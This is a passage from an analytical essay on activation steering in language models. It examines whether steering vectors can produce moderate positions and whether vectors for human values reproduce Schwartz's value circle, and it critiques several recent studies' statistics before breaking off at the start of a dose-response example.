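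*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves a theorem showing that the difficulty is not specific to CAA. Two groups have the same average if and only if no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. The theorem covers convex losses, including the logistic loss commonly used to train such classifiers. Equal averages rule out a better classifier because a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average, and under a convex loss, any spread of scores around that average can only add to the expected loss. The classifier therefore does no better than if every text sat at its group's average, and when the two averages are equal, every text would then get the same score, which amounts to a constant guess.

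A text's position on the line still gives some information about moderation. A cut-off set by hand at −0.5, with everything above it counted as moderate, would sort 75% of the texts correctly if the two groups were equally large. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance even when the averages are equal. But the linear classifier that minimizes a strictly convex loss would then give every text the same score, so standard training would not find such a ranking.

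A difference of averages can capture moderation if the model encodes tradition along a curve. Suppose it stores both θ and θ². The moderates are then at (0, 0) and the extremists at (−1, 1) and (1, 1), which average (0, 1). Subtracting the extremists' average from the moderates' gives v = (0, −1), and position along this vector separates the two groups.

Even in this example, detecting moderation is easier than producing it. Adding v to a strongly traditional activation at (1, 1) moves it to (1, 0), not to the moderate position (0, 0). The second coordinate now matches a moderate text, but the first still matches a strongly traditional one. No text in the example produces this combination. Whether the reply is moderate depends on which coordinate the later layers use. Adding v to the activation of a moderate text gives (0, −1), which is also off the curve.

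A zero vector cannot steer, but a vector's length is otherwise a poor guide to whether cancellation has occurred. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the distance separating the positive and negative averages and how strongly the steered replies expressed the behaviour.

### What a choice between two options reveals

Ideal-point models, in which people prefer whatever is closest to their own position, seem to count against any method built on two-way contrasts. There is a good reply to this. Suppose someone at position θ chooses between answers at a and b, and dislikes each answer in proportion to the square of its distance. Their preference for a over b is

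−(θ − a)² + (θ − b)² = 2θ(a − b) + b² − a²

Liking for each answer peaks at that answer's own position, but the θ² terms cancel when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference is linear in θ. With answers at 1 and −1, the difference is 4θ.

Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) use this result in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* to place legislators on a political map. They model each vote as a choice between a "Yea" position and a "Nay" position, with some random error. They point out that this model is equivalent to the two-parameter model used in educational testing, which is a dominance model. So people with ideal points, including moderates, can produce votes that a dominance model fits perfectly. The model also works in several dimensions, where the direction that decides a vote is the Yea position minus the Nay position. A steering vector is constructed the same way,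 so for choices between two options, the difference between two points gives the only direction that affects the choice.

A one-dimensional version of the approach correctly classified 89.9% of 444,326 individual votes in the 106th US House of Representatives.

Because of the same cancellation, a test of steering can give a moderate model and an inconsistent one identical scores. Suppose the moderate model is always at 0 on tradition, while the other is at −1 on half the prompts and +1 on the rest. Both choose between a strongly traditional answer at +1 and an indifferent one at −1, and a model at position θ picks the traditional answer with logistic probability 1/(1 + e^(−4θ)). The moderate model then picks it 50% of the time. The other picks it 98% of the time on half the prompts and 2% on the rest, which also averages 50%.

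Checking the prompts one by one would distinguish these two models, but it would not distinguish the first from a model that wavers between the extremes on every prompt. A smooth response to the steering coefficient is also inconclusive, because the curve rises both when a model moves gradually from −1 to +1 and when it jumps straight from −1 to +1 on a growing share of prompts.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* reports a curve of this kind. The model chose between extraverted statements, such as "I am the life of the party", and introverted ones, such as "I have little to say". With the most reliable vector, the share of extraverted choices changed steadily in one direction over the whole range of coefficients. This is good evidence that the vector has the right direction, but it cannot show that the model ever became moderately sociable, because no statement described a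 moderately sociable person.

Two-option tests can also miss overshooting. Abootorabi and colleagues measure success by how often a steered model picks an answer that expresses the target value over a neutral one. If these answers are at 1 and 0, the model's preference for the target answer is 2θ − 1, which keeps rising after θ passes 1. A model steered to an extremely traditional position of 3 would score even better than one that matched the target answer exactly.

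Asking about a moderate statement by itself would distinguish the model at 0 from the one that alternates between −1 and +1. In *Unfolding-Model-Based Visualization*, Chen, Ying and Zhang (2020) make the probability of agreeing with a single statement depend on its squared distance d² from the person, and give 2/(1 + e^(d²)) as an example. Under this formula, the first model always agrees with a statement at 0, while the second agrees only 54% of the time. For a comparison between two statements, Chen and colleagues use the difference between the squared distances, which brings back the cancellation.

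Two-option tests can also work if some of the options are moderate. The first model in the example picks the moderate answer 73% of the time both when offered 0 against +1 and when offered −1 against 0, while the second model averages 61% across the two tests. A test that always pits one extreme against the other has only one dividing point. Including moderate options adds others, just as different bills divide a legislature's members at different points.

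Even a score based on a varied set of votes can misrepresent someone whose views differ by topic. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (Gerrish and Blei, 2012) reports that a one-dimensional model accounted for 98% of votes in the House in 2009–2010, but only 80% of those by Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, and 83.3% of those by Baron Hill, an Indiana Democrat. The model gives both men moderate positions between left and right, but Paul consistently opposed foreign military engagements, unlike most of his party, and Hill strongly supported gun rights and opposed adoption by same-sex couples. A steered model could likewise get a middling score on tradition by being strict about family and dismissive of religion.

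The reply based on squared distances depends on the assumption that liking falls with the square of distance. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal's widely used method for analysing votes assumes instead that liking falls off along a bell curve. Using e^(−d²/2) with options at 1 and −1, someone at 1 prefers the nearer option by 0.86, but someone at 3 prefers it by only 0.14, because both options are so far away. The strength of preference therefore no longer changes linearly with a person's position. Clinton's *A Brief Primer on Ideal Point Estimates* notes that methods differ in these assumptions. Nobody has shown which one suits a language model's choices.

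The reply also assumes that people really are comparing the two options. The left-wing members who reject a moderate climate bill as too weak prefer it to the status quo, but may be holding out for a stronger one. Someone who agrees or disagrees with a single statement has nothing to compare it with, so the curve doesn't cancel. Most of what people ask language models to do isn't a choice between two answers either. The reply shows that linear models can describe two-way choices well, but not that a constant shift can make a model write moderate answers.

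### Straight lines across a circle

Another problem is that a straight line between two values does not follow the value circle. The values can be placed on a circle of radius 1, with self-enhancement at 0°, openness to change at 90°, self-transcendence at 180° and conservation at 270°. The straight line from self-enhancement at (1, 0) to self-transcendence at (−1, 0) has its midpoint at the centre, (0, 0), but openness to change, which is halfway between them around the circle, is at (0, 1).

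For values closer together, the straight line is a better approximation. Let two values be separated by an angle Δ, and draw a line from the centre that splits the angle in half. Each value lies at Δ/2 from this line, one on either side. Their sideways distances cancel in the average, which leaves a point on the line at a distance from the centre of

cos(Δ/2)

With ten values evenly spaced on a unit circle, neighbours are 36° apart and their midpoint has a length of 0.95, which is 5% short of the circle. The midpoint has a length of 0.71 for values 90° apart, 0.31 for values 144° apart, and 0 for opposites. Except for opposites, the midpoint points in the right direction but is too short.

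Other points on the straight line do not even have the right direction. A quarter of the way between values 36° apart, the direction is about 9°, which is almost exactly right. A quarter of the way between values 144° apart, it is 15° when it should be 36°. Equal steps in the steering coefficient therefore change the angle slowly at first, faster near the middle, and slowly again towards the end.

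Whether ending up at the centre is a failure depends on what the circle represents. If each point is the value that a text expresses, a text at the centre expresses no value in particular, and an experimenter who wanted openness to change has failed. The centre is a legitimate position if the points are people, since people who rate all values equally belong there. A person moving from self-enhancement to self-transcendence could well pass through a stage of caring equally about both, without coming to prioritise openness to change on the way.

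Rotating activations instead of shifting them could keep them on the value circle, but two opposite values don't determine which rotation to use. A half-turn from self-enhancement to self-transcendence can go through openness or through conservation, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions, infinitely many half-turns connect the same two points. Only examples of the values in between can determine the right one. The centre of the value circle also need not be the origin of activation space, so a rotation that preserves an activation's length could still take it off the circle.

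### How one vector changes ten values

Although a straight line misses the circle, it reproduces the conflicts between values very well. Read the strength of each value as the activation's position along that value's own direction. Steering towards one value by α then changes every other value by α times the cosine of the angle between them. With ten evenly spaced values and α = 1, steering towards achievement raises achievement by 1 and has these effects on the rest:

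| Values | Angle from achievement | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Power, hedonism | 36° | +0.81 |
| Security, stimulation | 72° | +0.31 |
| Self-direction, conformity | 108° | −0.31 |
| Universalism, tradition | 144° | −0.81 |
| Benevolence | 180° | −1 |

Steering towards an opposing value lowers benevolence even if no training text mentions benevolence. If a model's activations represent the circle of values, each steering vector also produces the trade-offs between them. The changes across all the values add up to zero, as they must when questionnaire scores are centred.

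Steering vectors may share a component unrelated to the circle, such as a tendency to talk about values at all. If all ten vectors have the same extra component of length 1, at right angles to the plane of the circle, and the values are measured along these longer vectors, every change in the table goes up by 1. Power and hedonism then rise by 1.81, universalism and tradition rise by 0.19, and benevolence stays the same, so no value falls even though the circle is intact. This resembles the raw survey scores, in which most values correlate positively.

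With two vectors, an experimenter can reach any point in a plane, as long as the vectors are not parallel. Let v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. To change the first value by t₁ and the second by t₂, the coefficients must be

α₁ = (t₁ − ct₂)/(1 − c²) and α₂ = (t₂ − ct₁)/(1 − c²)

Raising achievement and its neighbour hedonism by 0.5 each takes coefficients of 0.28. Achievement and universalism are 144° apart, so c, the cosine of that angle, is −0.81, and raising both by 0.5 takes coefficients of 2.62, more than nine times as large. Most of each coefficient offsets the opposing effect of the other vector. Coefficients this large are likely to damage the text.

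Steering that can reach every point in the plane still cannot produce every combination of the ten values, because the plane has only two degrees of freedom. Stimulation, the value placed on excitement and novelty, lies halfway between achievement and universalism, so an experimenter who raises both by 0.5 also raises stimulation by 1.62 and lowers its opposite, conformity, by the same amount.

Exact opposites such as achievement and benevolence cannot both rise in the plane. They can if a third direction raises every value, like the third dimension that Borg and Bardi needed for raw ratings. The experimenter would then need a third vector outside the plane, or a pair of vectors that already contain some of that direction.

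### Choosing the negative texts

How much of this shared component ends up in a steering vector depends on the negative texts. *EasySteer* (2025), a software package for steering, allows them to be either opposite to the concept or independent of it. For values, the negative texts could also express other values.

An invented example with three coordinates shows what each choice does. The first coordinate runs from −1 (openness to change) to +1 (conservation), and the second from −1 (self-transcendence) to +1 (self-enhancement). The third is 1 for any text that expresses a value and 0 for a neutral text. A conservation text is at (1, 0, 1) and a neutral text is at (0, 0, 0).

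| Negative texts | Vector for conservation |
|---|---|
| Opposite value (openness to change) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Neutral | (1, 0, 1) |
| Average of the other three value groups | (1.33, 0, 0) |

Contrastive pairs give the cleanest vector when their two sides are opposites, and opposites are easy to write for many traits. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses one prompt that encourages a trait and another that elicits its opposite, and *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a diplomatic response to criticism with a blunt one. It is less clear what the opposite of a value should be. The opposite of valuing tradition could be indifference to it, hostility to it or enthusiasm for novelty. Schwartz's survey has separate ratings for indifference and hostility.

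Using the conflicting value as the negative also assumes that the two values are opposites, which the experimenter may want to test. If the vector for conservation is conservation minus openness, then the vector for openness is openness minus conservation, and the two point in exactly opposite directions however the model represents these values.

Neutral negatives avoid this circularity because the experimenter never specifies which values conflict. *Steering Awareness* (2025) applies the idea to concepts in general, subtracting the average activation for 152 neutral words from the activation for a prompt about the concept. But the shared component remains in the resulting vectors. In the example, the neutral-based vectors for conservation and openness are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1), which are at right angles, so the two opposed values look unrelated.

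Neutral texts about values are also hard to write. In the dataset built by Abootorabi and colleagues, most of the positive answers are human-written arguments for a proposal. A language model wrote each negative answer using one of six strategies, such as questioning whether the proposal is practical, citing a case where it backfired, or disputing the argument's premise. Many of these answers are objections, so the resulting vectors may contain some general support for proposals along with the value. They may also contain some difference between human and machine prose. The researchers checked 100 of the generated answers by hand and judged 89 valid. The main faults were still expressing the value and differing too little from the positive answers.

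Subtraction can remove whatever all the values share. Before comparing their vectors, Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average of all 20. Let p be the average activation for texts that express one value, p̄ the average of p over all the values, and n the average for neutral texts. If n is the same for every value, the corrected vector is

(p − n) − (p̄ − n) = p − p̄

The neutral texts cancel out, leaving a contrast between one value and all the values. In the three-coordinate example, the corrected vectors for conservation and openness are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), which are opposite again. If the neutral texts differ from value to value, some of that difference remains. The researchers use the correction only to compare vectors. The CAA vector they add to the model is the plain difference, which still contains the shared component.

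Contrasting each value with all the others suits Schwartz's theory, which is about relative priorities. But the corrected vectors, like centred scores, must add up to zero, so twenty of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of −1/19, or about −0.05, even if the values have no structure. A few negative cosines are therefore no evidence of a value circle. A match between the negative pairs and the conflicts in Schwartz's theory would be evidence, because the subtraction does not determine which pairs are negative.

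## Whether steering vectors for values form the value circle

If a language model organises values as people do, steering vectors for compatible values should point in similar directions, and vectors for conflicting values in opposite directions. Abootorabi and colleagues (September 2026) tested this by computing a vector for each of 20 values and comparing every pair of vectors with the two values' positions on Schwartz's circle. Nineteen of the values are from Schwartz's refined list. The other is objectivity, the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view of the world, which earlier language research had added as a fourth part of universalism.

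### Comparing 190 pairs of vectors

The study's dataset contains 26,428 pairs, each with one answer that expresses a value and one neutral answer. Almost 97% come from a collection of arguments on public issues, in which three crowdworkers had marked the values behind each argument. The rest come from psychological questionnaires. For each value, the researchers sampled 200 pairs, used 90% to compute the vector, and kept the rest for testing.

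On a circle of 20 evenly spaced values, neighbours are 18° apart, so two values k steps apart should have a similarity of

cos(18° × k)

The predicted similarity is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart, and −1 for opposites, which are ten steps apart. The researchers subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one and measured the cosine between the vectors in each of the 190 pairs. They then ranked the pairs by predicted and by measured similarity, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ranks suit the theory because surveys support the order of the values better than any exact spacing.

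They applied this test to seven steering methods. Four of these start from the model's activations on the two sets of answers:

- CAA takes the average difference.
- Sparse activation steering (SAS) takes a similar difference after a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, has broken each activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.
- SphericalSteer rotates activations towards the CAA direction without changing their length.
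- ODESteer moves activations in many small steps, guided by a classifier that separates the two sets.

The other three methods, OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, derive a vector from a training objective that rewards the model for favouring answers that express the value. In the table, "fit" is the rank correlation with the circle, and "gain" is how many percentage points more often the model chooses the answer that expresses the target value when steered.

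| Method | Fit, Qwen3.5-9B | Fit, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (average activations) | 0.22 | 0.24 | – | – |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| OPT | 0.11 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

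In both models, the vectors computed from activations follow the circle to some degree, but the vectors trained on answers do not. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that averaging activations preserves the model's own arrangement of values, while training can produce any direction that changes the answer, whether or not the model represents the value that way. In Qwen, OPT raises accuracy almost as much as SAS does, but its fit is only 0.11. So a vector can steer one value well without containing any information about how that value relates to the others.

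The four methods that work from activations do not provide four independent confirmations, because SphericalSteer takes its direction from CAA.

Some of CAA's advantage over unsteered activations may come from removing a component common to all the activations, not from the contrast between the two answers. In Llama's unsteered activations, the average cosine between closely related values is only 0.003 higher than between values from opposing groups, whereas the gap for CAA is 0.40. A gap as small as 0.003 suggests that the unsteered activations still contain a large common component, which makes every cosine nearly the same. Subtracting the average from the unsteered activations before comparing them would show how much of CAA's advantage comes from removing this component.

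### Model size, family and instruction tuning

The fit improves with model size within each family. With CAA, it rises from 0.25 to 0.34, 0.41 and 0.46 as Qwen3.5 grows from 0.8 to 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-3 it rises from 0.13 at 1 billion parameters to 0.41 at 12 billion, and in Qwen2.5 from 0.24 at 7 billion to 0.33 at 32 billion. Unsteered activations show no steady trend with size in either Qwen family, so the improvement does not simply reflect more circular activations in larger models.

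Scores also differ widely between model families. Among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Falcon scores 0.20, Mistral 0.32, Llama-3.1 0.37 and Qwen3.5 0.46. Gemma-4, with 31 billion parameters, is one of the strongest open models in the study, but it scores 0.38, slightly below the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

I would not put much weight on the exact ranking of families, because the paper gives CAA on Llama-3.1-8B a score of 0.37 in the comparison of models but 0.50 in the comparison of methods. The higher score would move Llama from below Qwen3.5-9B to above it.

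The fit is worse for every method in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, which has been further trained to act as an assistant, than in the base version. The researchers call this "value geometry drift". The result comes from one pair of models, but it matters because most people use instruction-tuned models.

### What a correlation of 0.5 can hide

For CAA in Qwen3.5-9B, the cosines have a linear correlation of 0.475 with the circle, so the theory accounts for only about 23% of their variance.

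Even a model that copied the human arrangement of values exactly would score below 1 on this test. Abootorabi and colleagues compare their vectors with the predicted order, but in surveys using the refined list, benevolence and universalism swap places. Running the same calculation on survey answers would show what score to expect from people. Without that benchmark, it is hard to say whether 0.5 is poor or respectable.

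The reported p-values are extremely small, about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for CAA in Qwen, but they come from a standard test that assumes the 190 pairs are independent. The pairs are not independent, because each vector appears in 19 of them. If the vector for hedonism is unusual, for example, all 19 of its cosines are affected.

A permutation test would address this. The researcher shuffles the names of the 20 values, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often a random arrangement produces a correlation at least as high as the real one. Abootorabi and colleagues report no such test, but their result would probably pass one. By a rough calculation, the shuffled correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.08, and fewer than one in a thousand would reach 0.46. This is much weaker evidence than the published p-value suggests, but still strong evidence that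 the arrangement isn't random.

A bigger problem is that the similarities between vectors can be non-random without forming a circle. Suppose a model only sorts values into two groups, one of ten neighbouring values that mostly concern oneself and one of the ten that mostly concern other people and society. Every pair within a group has the same cosine, and every pair split between the groups has the same lower one. This model captures only a single contrast, yet its rank correlation with the 20-value circle is 0.55, higher than any score in the study.

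In the study's plots, values from the same broad group in Schwartz's four-group scheme tend to cluster together, which suggests that the vectors distinguish more than two camps. But the plots can't show how much of the 0.5 correlation comes from this finer structure. Recalculating the correlation within each half of the circle would show this, because a model with only two camps would have no correlation there.

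### Maps of ten values

Two other studies mapped Schwartz's original ten values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots, which were ordinary conversation rather than arguments about policy. The model answered each question without special instructions, and again after an instruction to prioritise a particular value. A second model judged which answers expressed the value. The study then subtracted the average activation for answers that did not express the value from the average for those that did, which gave one vector for the uninstructed answers and one for the instructed answers.

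For each value, the researchers then split the two vectors into a shared axis and a difference axis. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two components account for 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared axes. Ten unrelated directions would give about 22%, so the shared axes lie much closer to a plane than unrelated directions would. Plotted on that plane, the values cluster roughly by broad group. The difference axes serve as a control. They are less flat and show no circle, so the procedure doesn't produce a circle from just any ten directions.

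Values that lie near a plane can still be in the wrong order. To test the order, Han and colleagues rotated and rescaled the map to match Schwartz's circle as closely as possible and measured the fit with R², where 1 is perfect. They compared this fit with the fits for random directions and for the real axes with their value names shuffled.

| Model | Values compared | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled names |
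|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Four broad groups | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.556 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Four broad groups | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.464 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Four broad groups | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.472 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ten values | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ten values | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ten values | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

An R² of 0.6 or 0.7 for the broad groups is weaker evidence than it appears, because random directions get more than 0.5. They can score this high because rotation and rescaling can greatly improve the fit of only four points. For the ten values, the shared axes clearly beat shuffled names in every model, but they clearly beat random directions only in Qwen2.5-7B. In the other two models, the difference from random directions is less than 0.01 and the confidence intervals overlap. Han and colleagues describe the ten-value result as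 significantly better than chance, which is true when chance means shuffled names, but not when it means random directions in those two models.

There is moderate evidence for the broad groups in conversational data, but little for the order of the ten values. Surveys also support the two broad oppositions more strongly than the exact order, though that order is far clearer in human samples than in these models.

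*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) maps the same ten values with a method called ConVA. GPT-4o wrote short texts expressing a value, then rewrote each one so that the characters acted on the opposite value in the same setting. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets and used the direction that best separated them as that value's steering vector. In layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat, values from the same broad group have similar vectors, and so do the five values that Schwartz associates with growth.

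But the map also differs from the human pattern. Most obviously, the vectors for security and self-direction are similar, although the values conflict. This is surprising because the method should tend to make these vectors point in opposite directions, since the texts on the negative side of security often contain words like "freely" and "unpredictability", which sound like self-direction or stimulation.

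One possible explanation is that all ten vectors share a component. If acting on a value generally looks more admirable than acting against it, every vector will partly represent admirability, and this shared component could outweigh a real conflict between two values. Subtracting the average vector, as Abootorabi and colleagues did, would test this. Jin and colleagues instead conclude that the model has some conflicting understandings of values. That may also be true, but their map fits both explanations. They also report no score or random baseline for how well the map matches the circle overall.

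Both studies used instruction-tuned models. If instruction tuning generally weakens the circle, as it did in Qwen3.5-9B, it may partly explain why their results are less clear.

*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) directly scores how well the order of values in a model's map matches the value circle. The model, which was trained to check whether behaviour fits a person's values, scores 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. The main error is again that two conflicting values, here hedonism and tradition, are next to each other.

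### Could the texts produce the circle?

Vectors for related values may be similar only because the texts about them are similar. For example, arguments about nature and arguments about public safety may both mention pollution. The vectors would then partly reflect the topics people discuss with each value, and a circle could appear even if the model had no general representation of the values.

When Jin and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for texts about security, the positive examples were full of words such as "online", "digital" and "financial". The positive and negative sets shared only three of their 25 most frequent words. After GPT-4o matched the settings of the paired texts, they shared 17. Even so, when the researchers decoded the resulting security vector into words in another Llama model, the top word was "Installing", which suggests that some of the computing sense remained.

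CAA's subtraction cancels much of the topic that the two answers share, but not a topic that appears only in the answer expressing the value. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore ran three further checks, repeating the analysis with new examples, with paraphrased questions and answers, and with a sample that favoured examples marked with only one value. The table gives the fit to the circle.

| Examples | CAA, Qwen | CAA, Llama | No steering, Qwen | No steering, Llama |
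|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| New sample | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrased | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Mostly one value, where available | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The first two checks are convincing evidence that the circle doesn't depend on chance in sampling or on particular wording. But a paraphrase of an argument about pollution is still about pollution, so the paraphrase check doesn't control for topic.

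The check on single values is more revealing. If crowdworkers mark an argument with both universalism and benevolence, it can be used to build both vectors, which makes them more similar however the model represents the two values. Favouring examples marked with only one value lowered CAA's fit in Qwen from 0.46 to 0.32, and SAS's from 0.51 to 0.31. Only about half the examples in the new sample had a single value, so removing the overlap completely might lower the fit further. The researchers point out that the sample changed in other ways too, and that the fit of unsteered activations also fell. The drop therefore isn't specific to steering, but shared examples could still explain it because they would affect unsteered activations as well.

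Some overlap between values belongs in the data, however. *Value Portrait* (2025) found that each item in a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire correlates with an average of 2.62 values, generally in the pattern the circle predicts. A text that expresses benevolence will often express some universalism too, because the two values share a motive. Removing every such text would remove part of the structure researchers are looking for.

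A better control would compare the vectors with two maps, one based on Schwartz's theory and one based on how often each pair of values appears in the same text. If the circle still predicted the cosines after allowing for shared labels, those labels could not fully explain the pattern. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, used similar controls on related data, but they tested a program that detects values in text, not steering. They adjusted the program's predictions using Schwartz's circle, a randomly ordered circle, or a map of which values occur together. Only Schwartz's circle made the predictions more consistent with the theory.

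That result is less impressive than the design because the researchers used the same circle to adjust the predictions and to score their consistency. In a fairer test, they built the circle into the program's training, and it helped no more than a random order did.

The Moral Foundations Theory check is also relevant to overlapping labels. The theory sorts moral concerns into two families: care and equality, which protect individuals, and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, which bind groups together. Abootorabi and colleagues used 200 Reddit comments for each concern, keeping only those for which at least three annotators had agreed on a single concern. Cosine similarity between CAA's vectors was 0.10 higher within families than between them in both Qwen and Llama. For the three methods trained on answers, the difference was between −0.03 and 0.03.

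Shared labels can't explain this result, since each comment had only one label. But two families aren't enough to show that the values form a circle. The test is also weak, because there are only 15 ways to pick two of the six concerns as the individual family. Even if the correct pair gave the largest gap, that would happen by chance 1 time in 15.

*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that embeddings of the wording of Schwartz's questionnaire can recover his value dimensions about as well as human answers do. If so, a model can learn from language alone that "adventure" goes with "novelty" and not with "custom". A circle among steering vectors may then show that the model has learned how values relate, without showing that its own choices follow the same pattern. Testing whether they do requires steering one value and measuring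 the others.

### Steering one value and measuring the rest

Abootorabi and colleagues steered a model towards each of the 20 values in turn and measured how often it chose the answers expressing each of the other 19. This gives a 20 × 20 table of changes in accuracy, with 380 entries excluding each value's effect on itself. In theory, these changes should follow the cosines between the vectors, so steering towards a value should raise accuracy on neighbouring values and lower it on opposite ones.

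Some vectors are stronger than others, and some values are easier to raise. To remove both effects, the researchers subtracted the average of each row and column of the table. They then multiplied each adjusted entry by the theoretical similarity of the two values and averaged the products to get a score. The score is high if neighbours gain more than expected and opposites gain less.

They also grouped the pairs by their distance around the circle and checked whether the average effect falls steadily as the distance grows from one step to ten. A perfect decline scores 1. In Qwen, the four methods based on activations score between 0.33 and 0.83, and the three trained on answers score between 0.08 and 0.20. In Llama, the methods based on activations score between 0.43 and 0.99, but those trained on answers score below zero, which means that steering with them tends to help distant values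 more than near ones.

The transfer test is the study's best evidence that the arrangement matters for behaviour. It uses the model's choices rather than the cosines, so the result could easily have been different. Lee and colleagues distinguish between information that researchers can read from activations and information that the model uses, and this result suggests that the model uses the arrangement.

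However, the result doesn't show that opposing values fall in absolute terms. Suppose steering towards achievement raises accuracy by 12 points for power and 4 points for benevolence, and the expected gain is 8 points for each. Subtracting the expected gain gives power a score of +4 and benevolence −4, although both rose. The researchers say that steering "suppresses" opposing values, but the result supports this only relative to the average. Centred and raw survey scores differ in the same way.

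Keeping 10% of 200 pairs for testing also leaves only about 20 questions per value, so a single changed answer moves an entry by 5 percentage points. Averages over many entries can still be informative, but individual entries are too noisy to show which values conflict. A model with only two groups of values would also show a steady decline with distance, because values that are further apart are more likely to be in different groups.

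Han and colleagues found an absolute decrease in one case. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark built from text-based games with moral choices. Steering towards power increased both power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering towards benevolence reduced both. The circle predicts this result for two distant values, but the test covers only one pair.

Abootorabi and colleagues also tested whether fit to the circle predicts this kind of transfer better than accuracy on the target value does. Across seven methods and two models, the main transfer score has a correlation of 0.84 with fit and 0.78 with accuracy. With only 14 data points, that difference of 0.06 means very little. The gap is wider, at 0.18, for a score based on Schwartz's broad groups. Much of the 0.84 correlation probably arises because methods based on activations do well on both fit and transfer,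 while methods trained on answers do badly on both.

In Llama, steering strength may explain part of the difference. The three methods trained on answers raise accuracy on the target value by 6 to 7.5 points, compared with 17.6 to 19.9 for CAA, SAS and SphericalSteer. A method that barely changes the target value will not change neighbouring values much either. The score for steady decline does not depend on the size of the effects, so it is better evidence here than the main transfer score.

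*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested many behaviours in three models and found that steering one significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of pairs. These side effects followed only about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 when the researchers shuffled the results. A few strong patterns are therefore to be expected from steering in general, so finding them in a table of how steering each value changes the others supports a value circle only if they match Schwartz's predictions.

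Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about that match in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*. They gave Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT questionnaires on 17 values while the models played 100 characters, and once with no character. They also strengthened 25 sparse-autoencoder features one at a time. They then used an algorithm to infer a causal graph from the 2,525 sets of scores, with an arrow from one value to another wherever the first seems to influence the second. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a graph of the same values based on Schwartz's theory and common sense.

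The researchers then tested both graphs on new characters and questions. If a graph is right, changing one value should usually change the values that its arrows lead to and not the others. The table shows how often values in each category changed.

| Model and what changed it | Model's graph: linked | Model's graph: not linked | GPT-4o's graph: linked | GPT-4o's graph: not linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
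| Gemma, characters | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama, characters | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama, features | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The graphs learned from the models have some predictive power, although values that should have stayed the same still changed about half the time. In GPT-4o's case, linked values changed less often than unlinked ones, which is the opposite of what the graph predicts. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values are structured differently from people's.

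This is weak evidence against the value circle. Schwartz's theory covers which values are compatible but not which ones cause others, so the direction of every arrow came from GPT-4o. Many of the 17 items, such as anxiety disorder and breadth of interest, are not among Schwartz's values. The score also doesn't distinguish a rise from a fall, so a model in which achievement lowered benevolence would score the same as one in which achievement raised it.

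## Experiments on setting a value to a chosen strength

The experiments so far test which values change together. To find out whether steering can set a value to a chosen strength, experimenters have to aim for several strengths, measure the strength that results each time, and repeat the test on many prompts.

### What a dose–response curve has to show

Pharmacologists plot a drug's effect against its dose. Steering researchers can do the same with the steering coefficient, or with the strength that a prompt asks for. The control counts as graded if the curve meets four conditions:

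- **Order:** a higher dose never gives less of the value.
- **Usable middle levels:** some dose makes individual replies moderate while the text stays fluent.
- **Symmetry:** the value can go down about as easily as up.
- **Consistency:** the same dose has a similar effect on different prompts.

Averaging over prompts can hide a failure to meet any of these conditions. In this invented example, a judge rates replies to three prompts for concern with tradition, on a scale from 1 to 7.

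| Coefficient | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.3 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.0 |
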